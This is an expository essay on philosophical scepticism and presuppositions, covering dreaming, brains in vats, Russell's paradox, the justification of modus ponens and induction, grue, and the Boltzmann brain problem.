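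The study shows that some people can remember instructions, understand a question and do simple arithmetic while dreaming. This supports Wright's decision not to claim that dreaming always excludes sound reasoning. It also makes step 5 less obvious, since the sleepers heard the question, sometimes as if it came from a radio in the dream. Wright anticipated something like this in 1991, when he said that we would have reason to call a dream a kind of perception if enough of it responded to the dreamer's surroundings. The sceptic can still appeal to a dream that doesn't respond to the dreamer's surroundings at all.

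The study doesn't give anyone a test for being awake. The American correctly answered 8 minus 6 in his sleep, so my answering it correctly wouldn't show that I am awake. One sleeper in Germany correctly answered 5 minus 2 without realising they were dreaming. This person correctly believed that they were in bed in the sleep laboratory and had to solve problems sent by lights or beeps. But they also wrongly believed that the lamp was beeping, and thought that the sum might have been 6 minus 3. Konkoly and colleagues left this answer out of their total of 29.

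Such mistakes matter for research on dreams, which relies heavily on what people say when they wake up. According to *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams?* (2018), the philosopher Jennifer Windt's book *Dreaming* treats the reliability of these reports as a necessary default assumption, similar to a hinge. Konkoly and colleagues compared some reports with recordings of their questions and the sleepers' answers, and the two did not always match. So researchers can check at least part of this assumption, even if they have to rely on dream reports for almost everything else about a dream.

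### Brains in vats

The dream argument works equally well with other stories. Suppose that someone has removed your brain, put it in a vat that keeps it alive and connected it to a computer that sends it the signals your body used to send. Everything would seem normal to you, and any test you ran would be part of the simulation. Wright points out that the argument requires only that the victim can't detect her situation and isn't perceiving anything. Descartes's deceiving demon and the simulated world of the film *The Matrix* both meet these conditions.

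*Dreaming, Philosophical Issues* suggests that dreams may be more worrying than evil demons because they are common in everyday life. But since dreams are common, we also know a good deal about them, including that they end and that most of them are muddled. The brain-in-a-vat scenario rules out this kind of help from the start.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that a brain that had always been in a vat could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat". It would never have had contact with real vats, so its word "vat" could not refer to them. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't help someone who fears that a surgeon put her brain in a vat last night, because she learned the word in the ordinary way. In his half of Wright and Davies, Wright mentions a similar case, in which someone has been in a vat only since yesterday.

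### How far the fault reaches

The visitor can check for painted mules because paint changes an animal's appearance but not its DNA. If he suspects that the zoo has bribed the laboratory, he can send a sample to another one. The larger he supposes the plot to be, the fewer checks he has left, and if he supposes that it includes every laboratory and witness, he has none. The same is true of doubts about the stranger, the light or the thermometer. Whether someone can check a circumstance therefore depends mostly on how much else would be wrong if the doubt were justified. Small plots and local faults leave plenty of ways to check for them, as do most faults that people have any reason to suspect.

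Someone who is dreaming, or whose brain is in a vat, can't use anything outside the dream or the vat to check their situation, but other people can. Wright observes that "Wright is not now dreaming" is an ordinary empirical claim for anyone else. Three sleep experts scored the recordings from the 2021 study, and all three agreed that the sleeper was in REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. If one of the experts had wondered whether she was awake herself, a colleague could have recorded her brain waves and told her the result, but she might have been dreaming both the colleague and the result.

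## Presuppositions about concepts, logic and induction

Someone who is awake and sees well can still ask a question that makes no sense or draw a conclusion that does not follow. An astronomer searching for planets around a star assumes that the concept "planet" is definite enough to guide her search, that her reasoning from signal to planet is sound, and that what she has observed so far is a guide to what she will observe next. She has to examine these assumptions by thinking about them, using other concepts and more reasoning, because an eye test or a second telescope can't check them.

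### A concept that failed

The German logician Gottlob Frege spent over twenty years trying to derive arithmetic from logic. He assumed that every concept has an extension, roughly the class of things it applies to. The extension of "planet", for example, is the class of planets. Frege's Basic Law V stated that two concepts have the same extension exactly when they apply to the same things.

In 1901 Bertrand Russell was studying Georg Cantor's proof that every class has more subclasses than members. He wondered how this could be true of the class of everything, which ought to be as large as a class can be. Applying the proof to that class led him to the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. The class of planets, for example, belongs to this class because it is not itself a planet. But a contradiction follows when we ask whether Russell's class is a member of itself. If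 it is, it must be one of the classes that are not members of themselves, so it isn't. If it isn't, it meets the condition for membership, so it is.

Russell wrote to Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was already at the printer. Frege added an appendix admitting the problem and proposing a repair, which also failed.

Russell used the concept of a class to find the fault in it. His check was useful despite this circularity, because he assumed only for the sake of argument that the concept was sound. If trusting a concept leads to a contradiction, something is wrong with our assumptions whether we trust the concept or not. But Frege's years of working with extensions without meeting a contradiction had not shown that they were safe.

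Mathematicians kept most of the concept of a set and changed the part that led to contradiction. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo dropped the assumption that every condition defines a set, and let a condition pick out only members of a set we already have. Given a set A, we can still form the set of its members that are not members of themselves, but Russell's reasoning then proves only that this new set is not a member of A.

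In *Abstraction and Epistemic Entitlement*, Wright cites this work as a systematic attempt to deal with the failings of the intuitive concept of a set. He thinks it fanciful to hope for a final assurance that any concept is in good order. We can answer particular doubts, but only by using other concepts that we have not examined. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 makes the point precise for set theory. If the usual axioms are consistent, nobody can prove their consistency from those axioms alone, and a proof that uses further assumptions will not reassure someone who already doubts the axioms.

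A concept can also be clear and still presuppose something false. Wright's example is "Jack the Ripper", the name newspapers used for the person who committed a series of murders. Readers understood the name, but nobody knows even now whether one person committed all the murders. A detective who asks how tall Jack the Ripper was therefore presupposes that there was a single murderer. He could in principle check this independently by comparing the physical evidence from each murder.

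### Achilles and the Tortoise

Russell found Frege's mistake by reasoning, so he had to rely on rules of inference. In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, published a short dialogue in the journal *Mind* about a character who wants every such rule written down before he will follow it. The Tortoise asks Achilles to consider an argument from geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
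- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles asks him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, and some months later Achilles is still writing such statements in his notebook.

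The Tortoise agrees to every statement Achilles puts to him but never infers anything. An extra premise can't fix this, because it is only one more statement to infer things from. If the argument from A and B were incomplete without C, the argument from A, B and C would be incomplete without D, and so on, and no argument could ever be complete. So a rule of inference is not a missing premise, just as the belief that nature is regular was not a missing premise in the argument about white swans.

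In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, Paul Boghossian argues against requiring a careful reasoner to know that a rule is good before she follows it. In his example, he learns from a concert schedule that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. His calendar shows that today is the 20th, so he concludes that she is playing. He has used modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q".

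Suppose he may draw this conclusion only if he can know that his inference is valid, that is, that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose also that he can somehow just see that modus ponens is always valid. To apply this knowledge to the concert, he has to reason that if an inference has this form, it is valid, that his inference has this form, and so that it is valid. But this reasoning also uses modus ponens, which he may not rely on until he can know that his inference is valid.

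Validity alone does not justify an inference. Suppose someone knows only that x, y and z are positive whole numbers and that n is a whole number greater than 2, and immediately concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. This inference never leads from truth to falsehood, as Andrew Wiles showed when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but a person who had never heard of the proof would have no right to the conclusion. Boghossian therefore thinks that our most basic reasoning must be "blind but blameless", meaning that no belief about validity guides it, yet we are not at fault for reasoning that way. He suggests that we are blameless because following certain rules is part of having concepts such as "if".

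### Using modus ponens to justify modus ponens

The obvious way to justify modus ponens is to appeal to what "if" means. *Knowledge of Logic* (Boghossian, 2001) gives roughly this argument. Suppose that P and "if P, then Q" are both true. By the definition of "if", if both are true, then Q is true. So Q is true. This last step itself uses modus ponens.

Boghossian calls a justification of modus ponens rule-circular if it uses modus ponens without assuming as a premise that the rule is valid. He argues that if modus ponens is our only basic rule, any argument for it must use either modus ponens or a rule that depends on it. Such an argument resembles Alston's attempt to show by looking that perception is reliable.

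A rule-circular argument can support a terrible rule as well as a good one. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connecting word, "tonk", with two rules. From P you may infer "P tonk Q", and from "P tonk Q" you may infer Q. Someone who follows both rules can infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white" in two steps. If you challenge the first rule, she can use it to defend itself: suppose P; then, by the rule, P tonk Q; so if P, then P tonk Q. She can defend the second rule in the same way.

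Boghossian (2001) nevertheless argues that we can't simply ban rule-circular justifications. A ban would leave us with no justification for basic logic, either from pure thought or from experiment, because we also need logic to interpret experiments. If nobody could be justified in believing that modus ponens is valid, he argues, nobody would have the right to use it. That would discredit every deductive argument, including the one for this sceptical conclusion.

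Wright (2018), in *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, agrees that the tonk objection is not decisive, because modus ponens is valid, the tonk rules are not, and it is fair to suppose that only sound methods produce knowledge. But he raises two other objections. First, someone who reasons blindly may gain knowledge, but she can't responsibly claim it unless she can vouch for her reasoning, and then she is no longer reasoning blindly. Second, "modus ponens is valid" is a claim about every P and Q. To reach it competently, she has to consider whether each step would work whatever P and Q were, which already means asking whether her rules are valid.

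Boghossian has since changed his mind and, according to Wright, now favours an account based on intuition, a direct insight that does not depend on reasoning. In 2001 he had called intuition "a name for the mystery" rather than a solution to it, and *On the status and sources of the a priori* (2023) describes him as formerly one of intuition's more energetic critics.

Wright is not persuaded by intuition either. Scientists know that bats locate objects by echo because scientists can find out where the objects are in other ways, but we have no independent list of logical truths against which to check our intuitions. Moreover, if someone asks why you think there is a blue jay on the bird feeder, you may only be able to say that you can see it. But if someone asks why a claim must be true when it follows from each of two alternatives and one of them is true, you would reason that the claim follows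 whichever alternative is true. This reasoning uses the rule you are explaining.

Wright adds that widespread agreement doesn't help much, because people could agree just as widely about what is funny without having a special faculty for detecting comic facts. He concludes that we may rely on basic logic without having any knowledge of its principles. We have no reason to doubt them, and any attempt to justify them would have to rely on the same rules or on others no more secure.

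Wright seems right about checking. We can catch mistakes in particular inferences, and we can infer from a contradiction that some rule or assumption is bad. But we have no independent way to show that our basic rules are good.

### Changing the rules

Logic may still be open to revision. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" that we could in principle revise any of our beliefs in response to experience. If an observation contradicts a physicist's prediction, she can blame the theory, the observation or the logic she used to derive the prediction.

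Wright replies with the example of an eye test. An optometrist can't use a chart to test my eyes while using my answers to find out which letters are on it. Quine's defenders can answer that she could check the chart on another occasion, just as sailors can replace a ship's planks one at a time while at sea. But before the physicist blames anything, she has to know that her theory implies the failed prediction. She has usually not considered that question before, so she can't trust her answer because of its past success and has to work it out by reasoning.

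Boghossian makes a similar objection, but he allows that we might use experience to settle some disagreements about logic while relying on undisputed rules. For example, some philosophers have argued that quantum mechanics gives reason to reject the distributive principle, which takes us from "A, and either B or C" to "either A and B, or A and C". We could assess their argument without using that principle.

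Someone has even proposed restricting modus ponens. The logician Vann McGee (1985) used an example from the American presidential election of 1980. The polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, also a Republican, a distant third. Anyone who had seen them had good reason to believe two things:

1. If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
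2. A Republican will win.

Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer B from "if A, then B" and A. Vann McGee offered a counterexample based on the 1980 US presidential election, in which Reagan and Anderson were the only Republicans in the race. Reagan was well ahead in the polls, so people had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. They also had good reason to believe that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. Yet that seems wrong, because Carter was in second place. McGee concluded that modus ponens can fail when what follows "then" contains another "if".

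According to Wright, Timothy Williamson has used McGee to show that a person can fully understand "if" and still reject modus ponens. Wright replies that understanding "if" requires only being inclined to reason by the rule when one has no theoretical doubts about it. He also thinks McGee's example reveals a conflict between modus ponens and our habit of accepting "if P, then Q" only when adding P to what we know would justify believing Q. Either way, McGee could argue for restricting modus ponens because he could still rely on simpler reasoning.

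In lectures in the 1970s, Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty for Quine, who wrote as if a system of logic were a hypothesis that people could adopt. Kripke asked whether someone who does not already reason by a basic rule could start doing so by accepting the rule. Romina Padró later named this the adoption problem.

Suppose a man called Harry never infers an instance from a universal claim. He accepts that all ravens are black, for example, but never infers that a particular raven is black. We tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes us. Then we ask him the colour of a raven in a covered cage. To use the principle, he has to apply it to "all ravens are black", which means inferring a claim about this one statement from a claim about every universal statement. That is itself an inference from a universal claim to an instance. Accepting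 the principle therefore doesn't help him, because he could apply it only if he could already make the kind of inference it was meant to teach him.

Modus ponens raises the same problem. Suppose we tell someone that if she has accepted P and "if P, then Q", she should accept Q. She agrees and notices that she has accepted both. To conclude that she should accept Q, she has to reason by modus ponens.

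Even if we say that Harry accepts the rule only when he is ready to follow it, we haven't explained how being convinced could give him that ability. He might still acquire it by practice, as people learn how a bishop moves by playing chess. The problem affects only a few very basic rules. A student who already reasons by those can adopt a new rule of probability from a textbook. People can also abandon some rules deliberately, as intuitionist mathematicians did when they stopped inferring P from "it is not the case that not-P".

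We can revise logic one part at a time, as long as we keep enough of it to carry out the revision. This doesn't guarantee that the rules we keep are correct. If all humans had grown up with the same faulty basic rule, they might also have been unable to do without it.

### Hume's circle

The fact that bread has nourished us before gives us reason to expect that it will nourish us tomorrow only if we already rely on induction. This circularity underlies the Humean argument for scepticism. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argued that deductive logic can't justify the expectation either, since we can suppose without contradiction that bread will stop nourishing us. He challenged anyone who thought some other reasoning could justify it to produce that reasoning.

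Someone who expects every regularity he has observed to stop can support his method by its record, just as most people would support induction by its past success. Nearly all his predictions have been wrong, but by his own rule this makes the method likely to succeed next time. He is in much the same position as the defender of tonk.

We can check particular inductive methods. Doctors used to judge a treatment by whether patients recovered after taking it. They learned that many patients recover without treatment, so they began comparing treated patients with untreated ones. They discovered the weakness of the old method by generalising from other cases, which is itself induction. We can therefore revise inductive methods one by one, but we have no independent check on induction as a whole.

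### Reichenbach's argument

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953) agreed with Hume that nobody can show that induction will succeed. He argued that it is still rational to use it, because if any method will succeed, induction will. He compared our position to that of a doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient but does know that nothing else could. Wright sets out the argument like this:

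| | In a uniform world | In a haphazard world |
|---|---|---|
| If we use induction | We learn many useful truths | We learn few useful truths |
| If we use another method | We learn few useful truths | We learn few useful truths |

If nature is uniform, we do better by using induction, and if it is haphazard, we lose nothing by it. This argument works even if the chance that nature is uniform is tiny. But it has to be right about how we would do in all four cases, with and without induction, in a uniform world and in a haphazard one. In his half of Wright and Davies, Wright points out that a world without uniformity could be chaotic in many different ways, and asks how we can be sure that no other method would do better in any of them.

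Suppose wet and dry days follow no pattern, but a soothsayer correctly foresees each day's weather. Someone who forecasts from past weather will be right about half the time. Reichenbach considered such a clairvoyant and replied that we could use induction to discover her success. An inductive forecaster who watched her for ten days and then copied her for ninety would be right on about 95 of the 100 days. Someone who trusted her on a whim from the start would be right on all 100. The soothsayer's success is also a regularity, so this world is not entirely haphazard and seems to belong in the left-hand column. If so, the entry "few useful truths" is not always correct for the other methods in that column.

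We can also imagine a worse world, in which a demon waits for the inductive forecaster to settle on a forecast and then produces the opposite weather. The forecaster is wrong every day, while a neighbour who tosses a coin is right about half the time. If the forecaster notices this and starts reversing his forecasts, the demon will wait for the reversed forecast and produce the opposite of that. Reichenbach can't rule the demon out as unlikely, because his argument was meant to assume nothing about which world we live in.

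A more modest version of Reichenbach's argument survives. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz considers a forecaster who can see the forecasts of a limited number of rival methods and weights each according to its past success. If she can also hedge, for instance by forecasting a 50% chance of rain, in the long run she will do about as well as the best of those methods, even in a demon's world. This can be proved mathematically without assuming that nature is uniform. But she has no guarantee about tomorrow, and she may do badly if all the available methods are bad. Reichenbach's argument also seems to justify only acting as if nature were uniform, not trusting that it is.

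### Grue emeralds

Even in a uniform world, someone who uses induction must still decide which patterns to extend. Nelson Goodman showed how serious this problem is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using a word he invented, "grue". Let us say that a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. All emeralds examined so far are green, so they are all grue too.

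If we may infer that all emeralds are green, it seems that we may equally infer that all emeralds are grue. But the two conclusions conflict. Suppose a miner digs up an emerald in 2100 that nobody has seen before. According to the first conclusion it will be green, and according to the second it will be blue. (Neither conclusion implies that any emerald changes colour.)

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is suspicious because its definition mentions a date by arguing that whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things that someone examines before 2100 and to green things that no one examines before then. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define our word "green", as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

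Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past generalisations. This describes what we do, but it doesn't show that we will be right, since all the evidence so far fits "grue" as well as "green". Waiting won't settle the question either. If the miner's emerald turns out to be green, we can reject this "grue" hypothesis, but we can define another using the year 2200.

Wright suggests that grue may be the most serious problem for Reichenbach. Nature would be uniform whether all emeralds were green or all were grue, but in different ways, and the table does not show which uniformity to expect. Anyone who uses induction therefore also presupposes that her concepts pick out the right similarities between things.

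She can revise that presupposition piecemeal. In the nineteenth century, for instance, chemists discovered that people had been using the word "jade" for two different minerals, so a test on one piece of jade might be a poor guide to another. But to find this out, the chemists had to generalise about other substances, using concepts such as "silicate".

### What deliberating presupposes

Wright has another argument for relying on induction, and it does not require the claim that no other method could do better. Suppose I am deciding whether to take the bus or walk. I have to consider what would happen if I did each of them, for example that if I took the bus I would arrive by nine. In his half of Wright and Davies, Wright argues from examples like this roughly as follows:

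1. To decide rationally what to do, we have to rely on many beliefs about what would happen if we acted in one way or another.
2. Such beliefs are true only because there are regularities in nature.
3. So in deliberating, we presuppose that nature contains enough regularities to make many of them true.
4. We have no reason to think that it doesn't.
5. We can't opt out of making decisions, so we are entitled to trust that it does.

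He then argues that if a regularity makes a difference to what we observe, there will be inductive evidence of it, or at least evidence that it would explain. We know of no more reliable sign of a regularity, so it is reasonable to look for such evidence. The soothsayer doesn't undermine this argument, because Wright claims only that we don't know of a better method. If we met her, we could start using her forecasts.

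One objection is that needing something to be true is no evidence that it is. A prisoner may be able to plan an escape only if there is a tunnel, but that gives her no reason to believe there is one. Wright can reply that she doesn't have to plan an escape, whereas everyone has to make decisions, and even she has to decide whether to stay put. This difference is real, but it doesn't make it any more likely that nature is regular. Wright doesn't claim that it does, because he is defending a right to trust without evidence.

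Grue is a problem for this argument too. If all emeralds were grue, a jeweller could still deliberate successfully, as long as she expected emeralds that nobody had examined before 2100 to be blue. Deliberation presupposes that there are regularities we can find, but the argument does not establish whether we should describe them in terms of green or grue. Deliberation also doesn't require the regularities to last for ever. To decide about the bus, I need roads and engines to keep behaving normally only until nine o'clock.

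An inquirer could not independently check whether nature is regular enough for deliberation, because to decide how to check, she would already have to rely on beliefs about what would happen if she did one thing or another. She can easily revise those beliefs one at a time. If she learns that the buses are on strike, for example, she can stop expecting one to come and walk instead. But if she had reason to think that nothing around her was behaving regularly, she could not sensibly decide how to investigate.

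## Presuppositions about what exists

Someone deciding whether to take the bus relies on induction, but she also takes for granted that there are buses, that the driver has a mind, and that the journeys she remembers took place. She can check whether a particular bus is running, whether the driver is annoyed, and whether she remembers last Tuesday's journey correctly. It is much harder to see how she could check whether there are any material things, any minds besides her own, or any past at all.

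### From a hand to a material world

In his half of Wright and Davies, Wright describes a pattern of three steps that fits all of these presuppositions.

| | Material world | Other minds | The past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | My experience is just as if I had two hands | Her behaviour and physical condition are just as if she were in pain | I seem to remember that it rained yesterday |
| Ordinary claim | I have two hands | She is in pain | It rained yesterday |
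| General claim | There is a material world | There are minds besides my own | The world did not begin today, full of misleading traces of a longer history |

The ordinary claims go beyond the evidence, since I could be dreaming, she could be acting and my memory could be wrong. The general claims follow from the ordinary ones, which is why Moore could argue from the existence of his hands to the existence of an external world.

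Wright builds a sceptical argument on this pattern. Applied to the material world, it makes five claims:

1. I can justify claims such as "I have two hands" only by inferring them from how things seem in my experience.
2. My experience supports such claims only if I already have warrant for believing that there is a material world.
3. So I can't get that warrant by starting from my hands and inferring that there is a material world.
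4. I can't have warrant for it in any other way.
5. So I have no warrant for any claim about material things.

John McDowell and Hilary Putnam reject the first claim. As direct realists, they think that when I see a hand, I am aware of the hand itself and don't have to infer its existence from an experience. Pryor, a dogmatist about perception, rejects the second claim, so he can also reject the third and say that seeing my hands can give me my first warrant for believing in a material world.

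Wright replies by rejecting the fourth claim, arguing that we can have warrant without evidence. In 1985 he supported this by suggesting that "there is a material world" does not state a fact and so does not need the evidence that factual claims need. His 2004 argument does not rely on that suggestion.

McBride thinks this leaves Wright with much the same problem as Pryor. Suppose I start with a warrant to believe that there is a material world, and this warrant involves no evidence. My experience can then give me evidence that I have hands, and from that claim I can infer that there is a material world. I now seem to have evidence that there is one, which still looks too easy to get. Wright denies that evidence for a claim is always evidence for what follows from it, and cites Dretske's zebras as an example.

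### Cognitive locality

If McDowell and Putnam are right about perception, the sceptical argument fails against our knowledge that we have hands. Wright doubts that anyone can avoid the argument for every subject, because of what he calls cognitive locality. At any stage of our lives, we are directly aware of only some of the kinds of things we can think about, and we have to learn about the rest by inference. Descartes thought he was directly aware only of what his reason could show him and some facts about his own mind. Direct realists include much more, but everyone has to draw a boundary somewhere. Whatever lies beyond it is either unknowable or known through evidence of another kind. Anyone who relies on such evidence presupposes that there are things of the kind being inferred, and that the evidence is a fairly good guide to them.

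Wright's point is most convincing when applied to the distant past, because nobody is directly aware of things like dinosaurs. Palaeontologists infer them from fossils, and in doing so presuppose that there was a past for the fossils to come from. According to Wright, scientists who explain what they observe by unseen causes similarly presuppose that such causes exist. With other minds or the recent past, a direct realist might reply that I can see a friend's anger in her face, or that in remembering yesterday's rain I am aware of the rain itself.

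To avoid the pattern completely, we would need a way of thinking in which nothing lay beyond our direct awareness. Wright suspects that someone who thought like this could not think of herself as occupying one position in a larger world. He admits he has not proved such thinking impossible.

### Trusting a method and believing in its subject matter

Reichenbach's argument for induction has a counterpart for perception. We need to find food and avoid danger. If we can learn about the world through our senses, looking and listening are the best ways to do both, and if we can't, none of our other abilities will do any better. So it seems rational to trust our senses.

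Wright objects that this argument supports a method but takes the method's subject matter for granted. It starts from our need to find our way among material objects, and so already assumes that they exist. A spiritualist could argue in the same way that if the dead can hear us, a séance is the best way to reach them, and that if they can't, nothing else will work either. She might be right without having any reason to believe in spirits.

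The argument works better against a sceptic about induction, who normally grants that there are things nobody has observed yet and asks only why observed cases should be a guide to them. A sceptic about matter, minds or the past asks whether there are any such things to investigate.

The two sorts of doubt also differ in whether we can begin to check them. An eye doctor can test whether my eyes are working, though I may then wonder about the test, and about the test of that test. But I can't name even a first test for whether there is a material world. Wright's defence of trusting our eyes relies on the regress that checking them would start, so he concludes that the defence does not cover our belief in a material world.

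The same is true of other minds. A doctor who suspects that a patient is faking pain can watch him when he thinks he is alone, or perhaps scan his brain. These are sensible ways to tell real pain from faked pain, provided that patients sometimes feel pain. If she wondered whether anyone but herself had ever felt anything, the scan wouldn't help, because it would only show the patient's physical condition, and she would be asking whether a person's physical condition is evidence of a mind.

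### Five minutes ago

The best-known doubt about the past comes from Russell, who observed in 1921 that we can suppose without contradiction that everything came into existence five minutes ago, including people who seem to remember a past that never happened. When I remember yesterday's rain, everything that makes up my memory is happening now, and it could be the same even if there had been no yesterday. Events at different times have no logically necessary connection, so nothing that happens now or later can disprove the hypothesis. Russell used it to work out what happens in us when we remember, and didn't take it seriously as a theory of the world.

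Some philosophers have denied that the hypothesis is possible. *On remembering an unreal past* (1966) examines an argument for this denial by Wittgenstein's friend Malcolm, and James Cornman's reply. It concludes that if people seem to remember events and there are also records of them, it is logically impossible that the events never happened. A sceptic could answer that if only events that took place can have records, we may have no records, only things that look like them.

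We can check particular memories against diaries, photographs and other people. We can find out how old a rock is by measuring how much of its uranium has turned into lead. But if the world began five minutes ago, the diaries, the photographs and the lead began with it. Dating the rock this way presupposes that the lead came from uranium, so it can't show that the rock did not appear five minutes ago with the lead already inside.

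### Boltzmann brains

Russell gave no reason to think that the past is unreal, but some theories in physics seem to supply one. They involve entropy, which measures how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same on a large scale. An orderly state has low entropy because few arrangements produce it. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never decreases. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann argued that this is overwhelmingly probable but not certain. Particles moving at random will very occasionally fall into an orderly arrangement, which physicists call a fluctuation. The probability of a fluctuation in which entropy drops by ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so large drops are much rarer than small ones.

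Boltzmann suggested in the 1890s that the universe as a whole might be in a state of maximum disorder, and that we might live in a region where a fluctuation has produced some order. In 1931 the astronomer Arthur Eddington objected that a fluctuation large enough to produce a galaxy is far less likely than one that produces only a few observers. Later physicists concluded that the most common observer in such a universe would be a "Boltzmann brain", a lone brain that had formed by chance, complete with false memories.

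Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, estimates how common these brains would be. For even a minimal brain to form in the cold, nearly empty universe of the far future, entropy would have to drop by about 10⁶⁶, so such brains would form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). In a universe that lasted only as long as ours has so far, there would almost certainly be none. But if the universe lasts for e^(10¹²²) seconds, the number of brains is roughly e^(10¹²²) × e^(−10⁶⁶), which is still about e^(10¹²²) because 10⁶⁶ is negligible beside 10¹²². Even on Carroll's most generous estimate, no more than 10¹²⁴ observers would have evolved in the ordinary way.

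Physicists have to consider this possibility because in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. If so, the universe may end up at a tiny but fixed temperature and go on fluctuating forever. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that nothing really fluctuates in such a state, but Carroll admits that this depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics.

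If we are the result of a fluctuation, we can learn nothing about the past from our apparent records. Carroll's example is a photograph of a birthday party twenty years ago. Ordinarily, there was a party and somebody took the picture, but a fluctuation would produce the photograph alone far more often than a party and then a photograph of it. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* quotes the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's general version of this point, that we can treat an improbable state as a document of the past only if we presuppose that even less probable states came before it.

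An astronomer can't show that she isn't a chance fluctuation by repeating an observation. Suppose she detects faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, looks again, and finds it still there. If the radiation had reached her telescope by chance, it should have been gone a moment later. But Carroll argues that her only evidence of having looked again is her present memory of doing so, and in a universe full of fluctuations, most observers with that memory would also be fluctuations. As with dreaming, she might still find out that something was wrong, for instance if the radiation suddenly vanished.

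### A theory that discredits its own evidence

Many physicists reject theories that predict too many Boltzmann brains. They reason that if such a theory were true, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains, and we are not. Carroll thinks this is the wrong objection, because we have no evidence that we are not the result of a fluctuation.

He also distrusts the assumption that I should expect to be a typical observer, and borrows an example from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is an even chance that Jupiter has a trillion intelligent inhabitants. If it does, nearly all intelligent observers in the solar system live there. If I assume I am typical, I could conclude from being human that Jupiter is almost certainly uninhabited, without anyone having looked.

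Carroll himself objects that such theories are "cognitively unstable". Suppose I accept one because of what I have read about physics and astronomy. The theory implies that my apparent knowledge of physics and astronomy probably got into my head by accident. If so, I have no good reason to accept the theory. So even if it is true, I can't be justified in believing it. Carroll recommends giving such theories a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, before looking at any evidence.

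Like Plantinga's argument about evolution, this one concerns a belief that seems to undermine the reasons for holding it. But losing those reasons doesn't make the belief false. Carroll agrees that we can't be sure we aren't living in a fluctuation, but says we should dismiss the idea "if only on pragmatic grounds".

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Adam Elga (2025) uses a case of unreliable vision to argue that the threat of instability is an illusion. To take a made-up example, suppose I read a notice saying that the air in this room makes people misread notices. If I believe it, I should distrust my reading of it. But then I have no reason to think anything is wrong with the air, so I should trust my reading again, and so on.

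Probability theory gives a single answer. Suppose one room in ten has bad air. People in those rooms seem to see this warning one time in a hundred, whatever the notice says, and people in ordinary rooms see it one time in a thousand. Out of 100,000 readers, 10,000 have bad air, and 100 of them seem to see the warning. The other 90,000 have good air, and 90 of them see it. The probability that my air is bad is therefore 100/190, or about 0.53, and it stays at that value.

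But I must have learned these frequencies from something other than the notice. Someone who suspects that all her records are accidents has no other source for them, so the calculation removes the instability but doesn't determine what probabilities she should start with.

### Memory and the second law

*Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) examines what makes a record reliable. It defines a memory system as any physical system whose present state gives information about the world at another time. Two of the three types it describes can give information about the future as well as the past. The third relies on the second law of thermodynamics, at least in every known example. Footprints on a beach belong to this type. They are evidence of a walker only if the sand was smooth beforehand, and so more orderly than it is now.

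In *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, Rovelli and Wolpert (2024) use this connection against the claim that we are probably Boltzmann brains. That claim relies on laws of physics, which describe how things at one time are related to things at another. To discover such laws, physicists need to know about the past, so they have to trust their records. If we assume that the records are reliable, entropy must have been lower in the past, and we are not Boltzmann brains. Without that assumption, we have no reason to believe the laws that the argument for Boltzmann brains depends on. Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument's defenders to someone who convicts a man on one video while hiding a second video that clears him.

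They accept that their position is circular. We trust the second law because of our records, and records are reliable because of the second law. They think this does no harm as long as the whole picture is coherent and makes successful predictions. But we also rely on records to know which predictions have succeeded, so this defence will not persuade a sceptic about the past.

Wolpert and Rovelli were more cautious a year later in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (2025), written with Jordan Scharnhorst. They point out that Boltzmann's mathematics works the same way for the past as for the future. If all we know is that entropy is low at one time, we should expect it to be higher both before and after. Applying this to the present implies that entropy was higher yesterday, which is the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, while applying it to the Big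 Bang implies that entropy has been rising ever since. We cannot determine from the mathematics which time to choose.

Wolpert and colleagues think we should use everything we have good reason to believe about entropy, both at the Big Bang and now, which would rule out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. But we know about the Big Bang only from records, and marks in a notebook can't by themselves show that they record an experiment. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the only known way to establish the second law is, in the end, to assume it.

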